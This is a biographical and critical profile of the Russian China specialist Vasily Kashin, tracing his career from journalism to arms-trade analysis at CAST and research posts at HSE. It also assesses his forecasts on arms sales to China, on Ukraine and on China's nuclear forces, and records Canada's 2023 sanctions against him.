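# Vasily Kashin: from Chinese studies to military analysis at the Higher School of Economics

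## Training in Chinese studies and work as a journalist, to 2011

Vasily Borisovich Kashin (born 18 September 1973) is a Russian China specialist who writes on the Chinese military, the arms trade and relations between Russia and China. English-language publications also spell his first name Vassily or Vasiliy. He directs a research centre at the Higher School of Economics (HSE), a state university in Moscow. In 2023, Canada added him to its sanctions list over Russia's war in Ukraine through the *Regulations Amending the Special Economic Measures (Russia) Regulations*, published in the Canada Gazette, which include his full name and date of birth.

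Kashin took a degree in Chinese studies, worked for a Moscow business newspaper and for a news agency's Beijing office, and then joined a defence industry consultancy. His published biographies mention no military career. This background is much of what makes him interesting as an analyst. He already knew Chinese and had spent some time in Beijing when he began studying the Chinese army and its suppliers, and he brought a reporter's habits to his work on Russian arms exporters.

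Several institutions recur in Kashin's career. The Institute of Asian and African Studies is the part of Moscow State University that teaches Asian and African languages together with a region's history, politics or economy. The Institute of Far Eastern Studies, since renamed the Institute of China and Contemporary Asia, is the Russian Academy of Sciences' institute for China and its neighbours. The Centre for Analysis of Strategies and Technologies (CAST) is a private Moscow consultancy on the defence industry and arms trade. At HSE, Kashin runs the Centre for Comprehensive European and International Studies (CCEIS), which some English-language notes call the Center for "Complex" European and International Studies. He is also a member of the Russian International Affairs Council (RIAC), a Moscow foreign-policy think tank.

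### Studies and degrees

Kashin graduated from the Institute of Asian and African Studies in 1996, the year he turned 23, according to *Kashin, Vasily B*, a biographical note from PIR Center, a Moscow think tank that works mainly on nuclear non-proliferation. Degrees at the institute combined a language with an academic discipline. Students of China learned Chinese and studied the country's history, its economy, or its literature and language, so that they could work from Chinese documents in their field. The note does not name Kashin's discipline.

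1996 was a poor year to start a research career in Moscow. Ruslan Pukhov, who graduated that year from the Moscow State Institute of International Relations (MGIMO), the foreign ministry's university, told The Moscow Times (2014) that becoming an analyst then meant joining the "near-defunct think tanks" of the Academy of Sciences. He and a friend, Konstantin Makienko, founded their own company, CAST, instead. Kashin joined the Academy's Institute of Far Eastern Studies and, years later, also worked for CAST.

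The evidence for this first spell at the institute is thin. PIR Center lists it straight after his graduation and before his newspaper work, without dates, a job title or a research topic. Kashin also belonged to the institute much later. Carnegie.ru's *Vassily Kashin*, an undated author page, calls him a senior fellow there and lists his commentary on China's 2015 contract for 24 Su-35 fighters. PIR Center's single mention could refer to this later period, but that seems less likely, because its list is chronological where another source allows a check. It puts Beijing before CAST, as does the author note in Kashin's *Russian Perspectives on the Third Offset Strategy* (2017), a brief for a University of California project. If the whole list is chronological, the first spell began after 1996 and ended before he joined the newspaper.

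His research degree is Candidate of Sciences, which English texts usually render as PhD. RIAC's *Vassily Kashin* confirms that the field is political science. His biographies do not credit him with the higher Russian degree, Doctor of Sciences.

It is less clear where he earned his Candidate's degree. His HSE University staff profile, *Vasily Kashin*, lists the State University of Management and Lomonosov Moscow State University under education, without dates or degrees. Since his 1996 diploma is from Moscow State University, the natural guess is that he earned the Candidate's degree at the State University of Management, a Moscow university for management and economics. But he could have taken a second diploma there and defended his thesis elsewhere, for instance at an Academy institute. HSE, PIR Center and RIAC give neither the year of the defence nor the subject of the thesis.

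### Vedomosti and RIA Novosti

From research Kashin moved to *Vedomosti*, a Moscow business daily. The publishers of the *Financial Times* and *The Wall Street Journal* had launched it in 1999 with a local partner, Independent Media. PIR Center mentions the job, and so does Профиль's *Василий Кашин*, his author page at the Russian business magazine Profile. Neither gives his years at the paper or his beat. The paper's founding sets one limit, and his move to Beijing in 2010 sets the other if PIR Center's order holds. (Oleg Kashin, a better-known Moscow journalist of the same years, is a different person.)

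Without dated articles from *Vedomosti*, the best evidence of what Kashin learned there is how he worked later. In the 2017 brief, he estimated China's share of Russian arms exports, a figure that Russia does not publish regularly. A deputy director of Russia's arms-export agency had told journalists at the Zhuhai air show in November 2016 that outstanding contracts with China came to $8 billion. Kashin compared this with a total export portfolio of $52 billion and got a Chinese share of 15 percent. A newspaper reporter might make the same calculation, and it is only as reliable as the official's remark. The footnotes also resemble a reporter's sources, citing eight items, all in Russian, from news sites, trade websites, a blog and the state corporation Rostec. A short brief on Russian opinion would rely on Russian sources anyway, so the absence of Chinese ones is weak evidence of how he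 uses the language elsewhere.

In 2010–11 Kashin was deputy head of RIA Novosti's Beijing office, according to Профиль. RIA Novosti was then one of Russia's main state-owned news agencies. In December 2013 Vladimir Putin ordered it dissolved and gave its assets to a new state media group, Rossiya Segodnya, which kept the old name for its Russian newswire.

RIA Novosti's Beijing bureau was fairly young. In a first-person account published by HSE University, another Russian China specialist recalls hearing that the agency planned to open "a fully fledged bureau in China", applying while on the economics desk of a major newspaper, and leaving for China in 2004. Kashin followed a similar path from Chinese studies through the business press to the same agency. This suggests that RIA Novosti valued the combination of Chinese studies and business journalism, though one similar case does not establish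 a hiring policy.

The posting lasted two calendar years at most, and his biographies record no other period of work in China. In the 2017 brief, Kashin dates a slump in defence-industry cooperation between Russia and China to the years 2003 to 2010, and says cooperation was recovering before the Ukraine crisis of 2014. He was in Beijing at about the time the slump ended, but his biographies do not mention what he covered there, so it is unknown whether he reported on the change. In his next job, at CAST, he studied the arms trade.

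### Dated posts and the overlap at HSE

Kashin's biographies rarely give start and end dates. For most of his posts, the sources show only that he held the job at a particular time. One such source for his work at CAST is a book, Barabanov, Kashin and Makienko's *The Defense Industry and Arms Trade of the PRC* (2013), which the consultancy published with the Russian Institute of Strategic Studies. Another, for his academic posts, is *Russian China Expert Kashin* (2022), an introduction by MEMRI, an American media-monitoring institute, to an interview he gave to a Moscow newspaper.

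| Date | Post | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2009 | HSE, post not stated | HSE University |
| 2010–11 | Deputy head, RIA Novosti's Beijing office | Профиль |
| 2013 | Co-author of a CAST book | Barabanov and colleagues |
| January 2017 | Senior researcher, HSE; also at the Institute of Far Eastern Studies | Kashin |
| August 2019 | Senior research fellow, CCEIS | HSE University |
| February 2022 | Senior researcher, CCEIS and the Institute of Far Eastern Studies | MEMRI |
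| August 2022 | Director, CCEIS | HSE University |
| August 2026 | Director, CCEIS; chief research fellow, MGIMO; associate professor, Moscow State University | Профиль |

MEMRI's description may have been out of date when it appeared. HSE's announcement that Kashin, the former deputy director of CCEIS, had become its director is undated, but on his profile it appears between an item from October 2021 and one about an event in August 2022. A second version of the HSE University profile omits the directorship from the list of posts at the top, although news items further down still describe him as the centre's director. Since Профиль still gave him the title in August 2026, the omission is weak evidence that he had left the post.

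HSE dates Kashin's affiliation from 2009, but in 2010–11 he was helping to run a news office in Beijing, and he then worked at CAST. His biographies do not explain the overlap. The January 2017 author note lists his employers as RIA Novosti, then CAST, and HSE at the time, and mentions no earlier tie to the university. The courses on his HSE profile go back only to the 2020/21 academic year.

The 2009 date may still be right, since a university should know when it first took someone on, and author notes can be incomplete. But HSE does not say what job he held then, whereas the January 2017 note names one. Without evidence of what he did at HSE in 2009, it seems safer to treat that year as the start of a formal affiliation and leave open whether it involved any research or teaching.

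## Arms-trade research at the Centre for Analysis of Strategies and Technologies

After Beijing, Kashin went to CAST, a small company that Ruslan Pukhov has run since its founding in 1997. Pukhov described the business in Eremenko's *Q&A* (2014), an interview for The Moscow Times. CAST had about ten in-house researchers, and roughly ten more experts wrote for it regularly, while others contributed occasionally. Its budget was about €1 million a year, half of which went on salaries. Publications brought in a third of the income and market research another third. The rest came from odd jobs, such as organising a 2011 meeting on military affairs for the Valdai Discussion Club, a Kremlin-sponsored forum.

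CAST's main publication is *Eksport Vooruzheniy* ("Arms Exports"), a Russian-language journal that comes out every two months. The first issue had two subscribers, the military attachés of South Korea and the Czech Republic. CAST's readers now include government agencies, defence companies, embassies and journalists. The centre started a daily press digest in 2002 and an English-language magazine, *Moscow Defense Brief*, in 2004, and has published books since 2008.

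CAST says it takes no outside financing and supports itself through sales, but its customers include the government agencies and arms companies it writes about. Pukhov told Eremenko that CAST avoids public comment on matters concerning current clients, and that an analyst in this business who is not loyal to the government is "out". Most clients were Russian. CAST had turned down some Western contracts for fear of spying charges, although a United Nations disarmament institute commissioned Denisentsev and Makienko's *The Arms Trade Treaty and Russian Arms Exports*. It is unclear whether the makers of the S-400 and the Su-35 were clients when Kashin wrote about those weapons, but a CAST analyst had reasons to say little about the faults of a Russian product.

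### Open sources and the book on China

CAST works from public information. Before it published *The Tanks of August*, a book on Russia's 2008 war with Georgia, two reviewers suspected that some of the material came from a classified General Staff document. Pukhov told Eremenko that the whole book was based on open sources. One contributor, a municipal official, had studied the Russian army's actions through social media posts and YouTube videos.

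An analyst of the arms trade can learn a lot from a single contract. In June 2011 China ordered 123 AL-31FN jet engines from Russia for more than $500 million, according to a *Vedomosti* report cited in Karniol's *China Defense Industry Faces Homemade Engine Troubles* (2011). The order, at about $4 million an engine, suggests that China could not yet make enough good engines of its own. Air shows are also useful because exporters like to announce deals and delivery dates there. Company reports and the Chinese-language press are more useful for questions that Russian contracts don't cover, such as who controls a shipyard or how much of an arms maker's revenue is civilian.

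Kashin's main work at CAST, *Shooting Star* (2012), is a 176-page survey of China's defence industry and arms trade that he compiled with Barabanov and Makienko from Russian, Chinese and American sources. CAST calls the Russian text the original, but the known Russian edition dates from 2013 and has 272 pages, so there may have been an earlier printing. Kashin's 2013 paper "Military-Technical Cooperation Between Russia and China: Current State and Prospects" is listed in the economics catalogue EconBiz. CAST also credits him and Sergey Denisentsev with both editions of *Brothers Armed* (2014 and 2015), on the Russian and Ukrainian militaries and the annexation of Crimea. The book is a collection of essays by several analysts, so he presumably wrote only part of it.

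These publications also help to date his time at the company. Weitz (2012) already counted Kashin among CAST's analysts in *Moscow Experts See Growing Chinese Challenge to Russian Arms Sales*, a July 2012 review of *Shooting Star*. A book takes time to write and translate, so he had probably arrived by 2011 or very early in 2012. In April 2015 he signed a commentary for the Carnegie Moscow Center, the Russian branch of an American think tank, as a CAST fellow. By February 2016 he was writing for Carnegie as a senior fellow at the Institute of Far Eastern Studies. He moved between those dates, unless he held both jobs for a while.

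Weitz considered *Shooting Star* the most comprehensive study of its subject in any language. *Shooting Star* found that Chinese industry had gone from "nothing short of primitive" to building modern warships in quantity within about a decade, but still could not make the latest aircraft engines. It predicted that China would become a leading arms exporter and take customers from Russia, since both countries sold fairly cheap weapons to developing states. It also listed Russian deliveries to China since 1992: 178 complete fighters and combat trainers, 95 more in kit form, 12 submarines, four destroyers and 28 battalions of S-300 air-defence missiles.

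Weitz criticized the authors for never asking why China wanted such a military. The gap is real and fits Pukhov's rule about loyalty, though Weitz noted that Russian analysts and officials in general avoided the question. One of the book's findings soon became outdated. The authors wrote that China had stopped buying complete weapons systems abroad and now bought components, but within about three years it had ordered two of Russia's most advanced systems. Kashin wrote about both for Carnegie.

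### The S-400 sale

In the Carnegie Endowment's *Selling S-400s to China* (2015), Kashin argued that Russia risked little by selling China the S-400, a long-range surface-to-air missile system. He also argued that the system would change the military situation around Taiwan and the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims.

The usual worry about selling China the S-400 was that China would copy it, and there was some precedent. In 1996 Beijing paid about $2.5 billion for a licence to build 200 Su-27 fighters, then cancelled the deal in 2004 after building about 100, as The Moscow Times recounted in *Beware of Selling to China*. Kashin replied that outsiders often mistake bought technology for stolen technology because China insists on secrecy. He gave the example of the HQ-9, often called "the Chinese S-300", whose ground equipment he said Russian firms had developed on a Chinese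 commission. He added that real piracy was slow, as some European weapons that China obtained in the 1980s went into mass production only in the 2000s, and that Russia would have the S-500 by the time China could copy the S-400. According to the blog Russian Defense Policy, he also blamed much of the copying of Russian fighters on Ukraine's technical cooperation with China.

This answers the charge of theft well, but the commercial worry less well. Kashin noted that the HQ-9 had won a Turkish tender, which Turkey later annulled under American pressure. The fact that China paid for the design work does not help a Russian exporter who loses a sale to the HQ-9. Kashin also gave no source for his account of how the HQ-9 came about.

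Kashin's military argument was that a missile with a range of 400 km, fired from the coast of Fujian province, could reach all of Taiwan and some of the sea beyond. The Taiwan Strait is roughly 130 km wide at its narrowest and the island is about 140 km across, so a missile with half the range could reach little more than the western side. He concluded that China would be able to shoot down Taiwanese fighters "as soon as they take off from the ground", and that Taiwan's position would begin to look hopeless.

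That overstates what range alone can do. Radar beams travel almost straight while the Earth curves away beneath them, so an antenna at sea level cannot detect an aircraft 200 km away until it climbs to about 2,400 metres, or one 400 km away until it reaches about 9,400 metres. Putting the radar on a hill or using data from an airborne radar helps, but a fighter leaving a Taiwanese runway would not automatically be a target. The S-400 was still a serious threat to high-flying aircraft over the whole island.

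Kashin placed the launchers meant to cover the Senkakus in Shandong province, over 1,000 km from the islands. This must be a slip, by him or by the translator of the Russian original. The nearest stretch of the mainland coast, around Fujian and Zhejiang, is about 330 km from the islands. Launchers there could reach them, but with little range to spare.

The full 400 km range also depended on a new long-range missile that Russia had only recently tested. When deliveries began in January 2018, Shephard Media's *Confusion over S-400 deal for China* (2018) called reports of complete coverage of Taiwan premature. Kashin had expected China to get the system at least a year earlier, "most likely sometime in 2016". The size of the order was also uncertain. He put the contract at $1.9 billion or more, while *Vedomosti* had reported $3 billion for at least six divisions of about eight launchers each,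 a figure The Moscow Times repeated in *China and Russia Sign Contract for S-400 Missile Systems*.

### The Su-35 sale

The fighter deal is harder to explain. In November 2015 Russia announced that China would buy 24 Su-35s for $2 billion, as Domínguez reported in *Russia needs China to buy its weapons* (2015). The order was enough for one regiment. China was already building good fighters and working on two stealth designs, and parts of its government opposed buying any foreign weapons. In *Why Is China Buying Russian Fighter Jets?* (2016), Kashin dismissed the popular explanation that China wanted to take the jet apart and copy it, arguing that nobody could reproduce its engines and radar in a reasonable time.

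He suggested that China wanted the Su-35 as a benchmark for its own fighters. Most of the fighters China would fly over the next ten to fifteen years, such as the J-11B and J-16, descend from the Soviet Su-27, and the Su-35 is Russia's most advanced version of the same aircraft. Flying them side by side would show Chinese engineers how far their upgrades had got, how the Russians had solved the same problems, and what to do next. This would explain why China bought so few Su-35s, since it needed just enough to learn from and a large order would have competed with its own production.

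Kashin distinguished too sharply between learning and copying, though, because China could learn a good deal from an engine without reproducing it. National Security Journal's *How Russian Su-35 Fighter Engines Boosted China's Air Force* credits the purchase with exposing China to the Su-35's engine and its movable nozzles, and with speeding up upgrades to later Chinese jets. The outlet is not a strong source for this claim, but engines were the weakness that *Shooting Star* had identified.

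Kashin also thought the regiment might affect the balance around Taiwan, because the Su-35's radar can detect aircraft up to 400 km away, far enough to monitor Taiwanese airspace from the mainland. This is hard to reconcile with his remark that 24 jets would not significantly strengthen the Chinese air force. China already had dedicated radar aircraft for such surveillance, so the yardstick argument seems stronger than the Taiwan one.

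The title of a 2016 Moscow Times article, *In Arms Trade, China Is Taking Advantage of Russian Desperation*, implies that Russia sold because the West had cut it off. Kashin disagreed about both contracts, writing that talks had begun before the Ukraine crisis and that the two sides had mostly settled their differences by 2014. But the date when talks began does not show why the deal finally closed. In his S-400 commentary, Kashin allowed that the crisis may have sped things up, which fits the evidence best.

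He expected all 24 jets within two years. On 1 November 2016, at an air show in China, Russian officials said that deliveries would start that year, with four aircraft by the end of December and the rest over several years. Russia later offered more Su-35s, according to Peck, in *Why Does China Buy All of Russia's Best Fighters Jets?*

Kashin also forecast that Russian arms sales to China would soon return from $1.5–2 billion a year to the $2.7 billion of their "golden age" around 2000. *The Changing Nature and Implications of Russian Military Transfers to China*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, later gave an average of about $1 billion a year, using figures from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. According to the paper, this was probably well below the real revenue, partly because S-400 deliveries were still pending. Kashin's starting figure was already higher,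 so the two estimates were calculated differently, and comparing them does not show whether his forecast was right. He gave further totals in his 2017 brief on the Third Offset Strategy, a US programme for keeping a military lead through new technology.

### Columns for a wider audience

At CAST, Kashin also wrote opinion columns for *Vedomosti*, his old newspaper, on subjects well beyond China. The Moscow Times ran several of them in English. *Despite Cheap Wigs, the CIA Are Big Spenders* (The Moscow Times, 2013) discusses Ryan Fogle, an American diplomat whom Russia's security service, the FSB, caught trying to recruit one of its officers. Fogle supposedly offered $100,000 for a first meeting and $1 million a year after that. Kashin read this as a policy of paying more and risking more. For comparison, Moscow had paid Aldrich Ames, its spy inside the CIA, $4.6 million between 1985 and 1994.

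The two sums were close in real terms, since the roughly $500,000 a year that Ames earned was worth almost $1 million in 2013 prices. Fogle's letter also promised only "up to" $1 million, according to The American Conservative's *Spycraft in Moscow*, so the actual pay could have been lower. Kashin's comparison with Naji Sabri, an Iraqi foreign minister whom the CIA paid just $100,000, was better. He was also more convincing about the wig, map and compass that the Russian media mocked Fogle for carrying. He thought them sensible tools in a city full of cameras, and The American Conservative agreed.

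On 7 May 2014, in *Why Russia Will Not Meddle in Eastern Ukraine*, Kashin wrote that "for the time being" Russian leaders had decided against "an overt military intervention" in southern and eastern Ukraine. He argued that Moscow feared large-scale sanctions and did not want to risk its economy for a poor region whose people had mixed feelings about Russia. As evidence, he pointed to the rebels' hunting rifles and outdated guns, and to the absence of the well-equipped soldiers without insignia seen in Crimea. He wrote that the separatist commander Igor Strelkov was "most likely" acting on his own, and that Russia would probably limit itself to diplomatic protests and propaganda.

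For about two months this looked right. The separatists begged for troops and got none, and Putin asked parliament to withdraw his authority to use force in Ukraine, as Jarábik described in *Putin's U(kraine)-Turn*. By 17 November, Jarábik was writing in *Frozen Donbas?* (2014) that Russia was invading "again". NATO and the OSCE, the European security organisation with monitors in Ukraine, had confirmed that heavy weapons were coming in, which Moscow denied. Andrew Wood, a British Russia specialist, was certain that Russian troops were fighting there.

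Kashin's forecast was literally correct, because he had ruled out only overt intervention, and only for the time being. Russia did not invade openly until February 2022. But his prediction of what Russia would do instead proved wrong within months, when it sent weapons and men. So did his expectation, in the summary of *Russia will not risk entanglement in southeast Ukraine*, a parallel piece in the Kyiv Post, that Moscow would let Kyiv gradually win back the east. His argument also had a weakness visible at the time. He expected the West to keep adding sanctions over Crimea whatever Moscow did next, so the threat of more sanctions gave Moscow little reason to hold back.

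In *A New, Senseless Cold War Is Now Inevitable*, published in The Moscow Times in 2014, Kashin wrote that Russia could not cut off support to the rebels, and that Western pressure would continue because of Crimea even if it did. Trenin (2014) had already announced a new cold war that March in *Welcome to Cold War II*. Kashin added a forecast. He expected EU sanctions to last for years, outside pressure to strengthen the Russian government, and the economy to grow again after a hard transition. Eventually, he wrote, both sides would see that the conflict was senseless and reconcile, as the United States and China had around 1970.

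He was right that the sanctions would last. His economic case relied on Iran's growth from 2001 to 2010, most of which came before the harshest sanctions, so it showed little about growth under severe pressure. He also thought Chinese experts were probably close to the truth in saying that the crisis had given China a ten-year break from its rivalry with the United States, but Washington's trade war with Beijing began in 2018.

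In *Why Russia's 'Pivot to China' Was All Talk and Little Action*, published in June 2016, Kashin argued that the Kremlin's turn to Asia had produced no breakthrough. China's share of Russian trade had tripled since the start of the century, but that growth began before the crisis, and the big 2014 gas contract followed many years of talks. In his view, the one real opening came in late 2014, when oil prices were falling, sanctions were hurting Russia, and a near-panicked Moscow would have agreed to almost anything, including Chinese control of much of its energy sector. The Chinese moved too slowly, and by mid-2015 the panic had passed.

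The Carnegie Endowment (2016) published a contrary analysis the same month. It described Russia as drifting "slowly but surely" into China's embrace and cited the S-400 and Su-35 sales as signs that Moscow had lost its old fear of arming China. Both views describe slow movement in one direction and differ mainly on whether the crisis caused it. Kashin kept to his position in *Still No Pivot* (2017). He called the official target of $200 billion in trade by 2020 unrealistic, since trade was only then climbing back towards its 2013 level of $88.8 billion. He also told Western readers not to expect a decline. He wrote that officials, soldiers and businesspeople in the two countries were growing closer, but that a qualitative shift would take decades.

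## Posts at the Academy of Sciences and the Higher School of Economics

By January 2017 Kashin was working for two state institutions, HSE and the Institute of Far Eastern Studies, where he had probably started out after university. His author note in Saalman's *China–Russia Relations and Regional Dynamics* (2017), a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) volume, lists his HSE post in the Faculty of World Economy and International Affairs. The note gives his other employer as the "Institute of the Russian Far East", a mistranslation that also appears elsewhere in English.

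### Promotion at CCEIS

Kashin was a senior research fellow at CCEIS by August 2019, when RIAC published his article "Russia and China: Union or Strategic Uncertainty?" By 16 March 2021 he was deputy director, the title CCEIS used for him when he took part in an online discussion of a book on technology and great-power politics by Glenn Diesen, a professor in Norway. He also headed the centre's sector on international military-political and military-economic issues. That post is undated, so he may have held it before he became deputy director or at the same time.

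Kashin became director of CCEIS when his predecessor, Anastasia Likhacheva, became dean of the faculty, an appointment HSE University announced on 16 November 2021. She replaced Sergei Karaganov, a political scientist who had created the faculty and led it for more than 15 years, and who stayed on as its research supervisor, according to HSE University's *S.A.Karaganov*. CCEIS reported her move and Kashin's promotion together in an undated notice, which appears in its news feed between items on events of 8–9 November and 18 November. He therefore probably took over in the middle of that month, about nine months before the first dated mention of him as director.

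Likhacheva had worked on sanctions, the Russian Far East and Eurasian integration, while Kashin, the centre's new director, specialised in China and military affairs. His team of staff and postdoctoral researchers at the centre had already begun regularly monitoring China's development. He also co-wrote a report on the international side of Russia's Arctic policy with four CCEIS colleagues, under Karaganov's leadership.

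Despite the word "European" in its name, CCEIS covers much of the world, and officials are an important part of its audience. The centre says it has produced more than 200 policy briefs for public authorities in five years and received over 100 letters of commendation, from bodies that include the foreign ministry, the Presidential Administration, the Security Council and the General Staff. These are its own figures, and letters of thanks are easy for a ministry to send, but they do show who the centre's clients are. Kashin's published articles are presumably only part of what he and his staff write, and outsiders cannot easily judge the rest.

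The centre also runs Russian–Chinese summer schools, exchanges with other Eurasian countries and meetings with foreign experts. Its partners include the foreign ministry and East China Normal University in Shanghai. The centre turned 20 in 2026, and that October *Vedomosti* published a press release on the opening of an anniversary conference at HSE.

### Teaching and the Centre for Strategic Analysis

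Kashin's main course at HSE University is on security in the Asia-Pacific region, and he teaches it in English to master's students. HSE lists it for 2020/21 to 2022/23 and for 2024/25. In 2020/21 he also taught China's political history in Russian to final-year undergraduates. By 2024/25 he was running a research seminar on China's international relations for both years of the master's programme. HSE named him a Best Teacher in 2024, and he sits on its Academic Council.

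Kashin supervises three doctoral theses: one on the doctrine and organisation of Japan's Self-Defense Forces, one on Chinese–Russian cooperation in nuclear energy, and one on China's part in global cybersecurity governance from 1995 to 2021. He kept at least some professional contact with Western institutions after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. That August, he spoke at an online camp of the Arms Control Negotiation Academy, a training programme for young specialists. People from Harvard, the Wilson Center in Washington and a Frankfurt peace research institute had helped to prepare the camp.

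HSE's profile for 2024/25 lists a second directorship for him, at the Centre for Strategic Analysis, which is part of the university's Institute for Global Military Economics and Strategy. *Russia stepping up militarization of higher education*, a report by the Ukrainian state news agency Ukrinform, cites the British Defence Ministry as saying that Karaganov set up the institute in February 2024. Its head was to be Admiral Sergei Avakyants, who had lost command of Russia's Pacific Fleet the previous April. According to the ministry, the institute would concentrate on other countries' defence industries and also study strategic deterrence and the role of nuclear weapons. Most of its staff would come from HSE faculties, with some researchers from military academies.

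British intelligence expected the institute to bring Russian universities and the defence sector closer together. The source is hostile, but the forecast is modest, since the institute's first head was an admiral. The programme suits Kashin, who had written about foreign defence industries since his time at CAST and about deterrence since at least 2017. It is less clear what his own centre has produced and whether he still runs it. The posts listed for him in Профиль in August 2026 do not include it.

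### Posts in 2026 and the end of the Academy job

Besides the directorship of CCEIS, Профиль lists Kashin as chief research fellow at the Centre for Comprehensive Chinese Studies and Regional Projects at MGIMO and associate professor in the international security department of Moscow State University's Faculty of World Politics. Chief research fellow is the top grade for a Russian researcher, two above the senior grade he had held at HSE. On 20 November 2026, the Moscow radio station Govorit Moskva still introduced him as the director of CCEIS.

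Besides RIAC, he belongs to the Valdai Discussion Club, according to PIR Center. Профиль also lists him as a member of the Council for Foreign and Defense Policy, an association of Russian foreign-policy specialists and a partner of CCEIS.

The Academy post has very probably ended, though the date is uncertain. MEMRI's *Russian Researcher Kashin Downplays Possibility Of War Between Russia And NATO* (2022), a translated interview from January of that year, still placed him at the institute, as did MEMRI's introduction to another interview in February. But both also gave his old rank at CCEIS, so their information about the Academy post may have been out of date too. PIR Center's biography, marked April 2024, mentions the institute only as a former employer, and the 2026 list omits it.

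Kashin keeps a connection with the institute. In 2024/25 he was an associate professor in a department that HSE runs jointly with it. That is a university job, so it does not show that the Academy still employs him.

### Two studies of China's nuclear forces

In his section of the SIPRI volume, Kashin asked how China's nuclear build-up would change American and Russian behaviour. He traced the build-up to the 1990s, and some programmes to the late 1980s, and concluded that it was not a reaction to George W. Bush or Barack Obama. The submarine base on Hainan, for example, dated from a very different political period. He also described slow, steady growth at the organisations that make China's warheads and missiles, where staff numbers had generally risen by 25–40 percent.

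His most important prediction was that China would put its nuclear forces on alert "in the near future". China had said that it stored its warheads apart from its missiles, under a special unit called Base 22. Kashin thought this had to change because China was building early-warning radars, had reportedly launched an experimental satellite that could detect missiles by infrared, and was about to have working ballistic-missile submarines. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, so early warning is of little use if the warheads are in a depot, and a submarine on patrol has to carry its warheads with it. He warned that mistakes and malfunctions were likely in the first years, as the Americans and Soviets had found.

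The submarine half of this argument is stronger, because early warning also gives a country time to scatter its mobile launchers or shelter its leaders, and neither requires a warhead on every missile. Kashin cited leaked sections of a 2004 manual for China's missile force as evidence that China was considering more than that. He said they indicated that China had long been thinking about launch on warning, which means firing before the enemy's missiles land.

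The section cites only that manual and an English translation of an excerpt from it by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group. It gives no source for its other claims, including the staffing figures, one of which is odd. Kashin wrote that "just" 20 percent of the workers at a warhead assembly plant had doctorates, as a sign of how long it takes to train specialists, but that would be a remarkably high share for a factory.

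He was franker about Russia than one might expect from someone who had come from CAST. He wrote that the Russian government did not see China as a likely threat "as long as the current political system in China persists". Even so, he thought Russian nuclear planners had to take the Chinese arsenal into account, because weapons programmes last for decades and even unlikely scenarios matter. He thought the United States could wait and see, and would prefer to spend on its navy and missile defence. Russia had a technological lead but a smaller economy, so it would want to prepare early for a Chinese–American arms race, which he thought might wreck existing arms control sometime between 2020 and 2030. He expected Russia to become more reluctant to cut its own arsenal as a result.

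Some of Kashin's predictions have held up. He thought any attempt to bring China into the Russian–American nuclear dialogue had almost no chance of success, and Beijing refused when the Trump administration pressed it to join in 2020. He also thought that American progress in hypersonic weapons, directed-energy weapons and missile defence could push Russia and China to work together in those fields. In October 2019 Putin said that Russia was helping China to build a missile early-warning system, which is close to the cooperation Kashin described.

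Kashin returned to the subject in *Политика КНР по строительству силового компонента системы стратегического сдерживания в 2020-е годы* (2023), a 13-page article in the Russian journal *World Economy and International Relations*. The title means roughly "China's policy on building the military component of its strategic deterrence system in the 2020s". This time he used Chinese documents and publications to examine how China's official thinking on deterrence had changed since the late 2010s, and what the changes would mean for the size and quality of its forces.

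Kashin found that China was building a new system, with nuclear and non-nuclear parts, to protect itself from nuclear attack and to keep the United States out of conflicts involving China in the Asia-Pacific, including any conflict over Taiwan. He expected China to finish the system by about 2027 and thought it would put much more strain on the American armed forces around the world.

The second purpose matters most because it was Kashin's answer to why China wanted such a strong military, a question Weitz had found missing from *Shooting Star*. The SIPRI section barely addressed it either. If Kashin is right, conventional missiles aimed at American bases and nuclear missiles aimed at American cities are part of the same effort to make Washington stay away, which changes how to measure Chinese power. In 2017 he had noted that China was integrating its nuclear and conventional missile forces,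 but he had treated their effects on American policy separately.

The 2027 date deserves more caution, because Kashin's forecast may be based more on Chinese plans than on an independent estimate of how the work was going. The Chinese army's centenary falls in 2027, and Beijing had already made that year a target for military modernisation. The forecast will also be hard to check, since there is no clear point at which a deterrence system is complete.

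In comments quoted by Govorit Moskva, Kashin still dismisses the idea that nuclear weapons are losing their role. He argues that they matter more militarily than they did in the Cold War because modern digital economies are highly vulnerable to them.

### The January 2022 interview

On 1 January 2022, with Russian troops massed near Ukraine, the Russian journalist Roman Tyukavkin asked Kashin whether war could break out in the new year. MEMRI published a translation two days later. Its introduction says that Kashin "downplays the possibility of war erupting in 2022", which is broader than what he said.

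Kashin called a war between Russia and NATO "extremely unlikely". He thought both sides were looking for a compromise and would not fight even if they failed to find one, because a full-scale war between nuclear powers could end the world in its present form. He did not rule out fighting in Ukraine. "In an extreme case", he said, "various events" might occur there, but NATO would definitely not defend the country. He also allowed for a clash at sea in which one ship might sink, but thought even this would not lead to a full-scale war. When Tyukavkin asked whether 2022 would be peaceful apart from local clashes, Kashin said he hoped there would be none of those either.

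Russia invaded Ukraine less than eight weeks later. NATO members sent weapons and money but did not go to war with Russia, so Kashin was right on the question he answered most firmly. But he gave his audience very little warning. "Various events" is a feeble description of the largest war in Europe since 1945, and could easily have left readers reassured. His 2014 column on eastern Ukraine had a similar problem.

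MEMRI's headline is also misleading because it quotes Kashin as saying of the United States that "we can't even compete". In the interview he was talking about navies, and he explained that Russia had not re-equipped its fleet on any scale. He gave the Americans the edge in the air too, but credited Russia with combat experience, some superior missiles and a local advantage in the Black Sea, the eastern Baltic, Belarus and possibly eastern Ukraine.

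He was just as calm about Taiwan, calling a Chinese–American war over the island highly unlikely in 2022, and none broke out. He said China would match overall American military power only by 2050, although the Chinese were aiming for 2035. He thought China had a chance of winning a local war in the western Pacific, because nearly all its forces were in one theatre while the Americans had to spread theirs across the world.

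### Canadian sanctions

Canada sanctioned Kashin on 20 September 2023. He is entry 1355 in an amendment to its Russia regulations, SOR/2023-191, which added 42 people and 21 organisations. The listing effectively freezes his assets. People in Canada and Canadians abroad may not deal in his property, do business with him or provide him with services, and a serious breach can lead to up to five years in prison.

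Along with Kashin, Canada listed most of the organisations in his professional circle, including HSE, RIAC, the Valdai Discussion Club, the Council for Foreign and Defense Policy, and MGIMO, where he now works. It also listed PIR Center and the Russian Institute for Strategic Studies, which co-published his 2013 book. The entries near his are mostly foreign-policy figures, including Dmitri Trenin, Andrey Kortunov and MGIMO's rector, Anatoly Torkunov.

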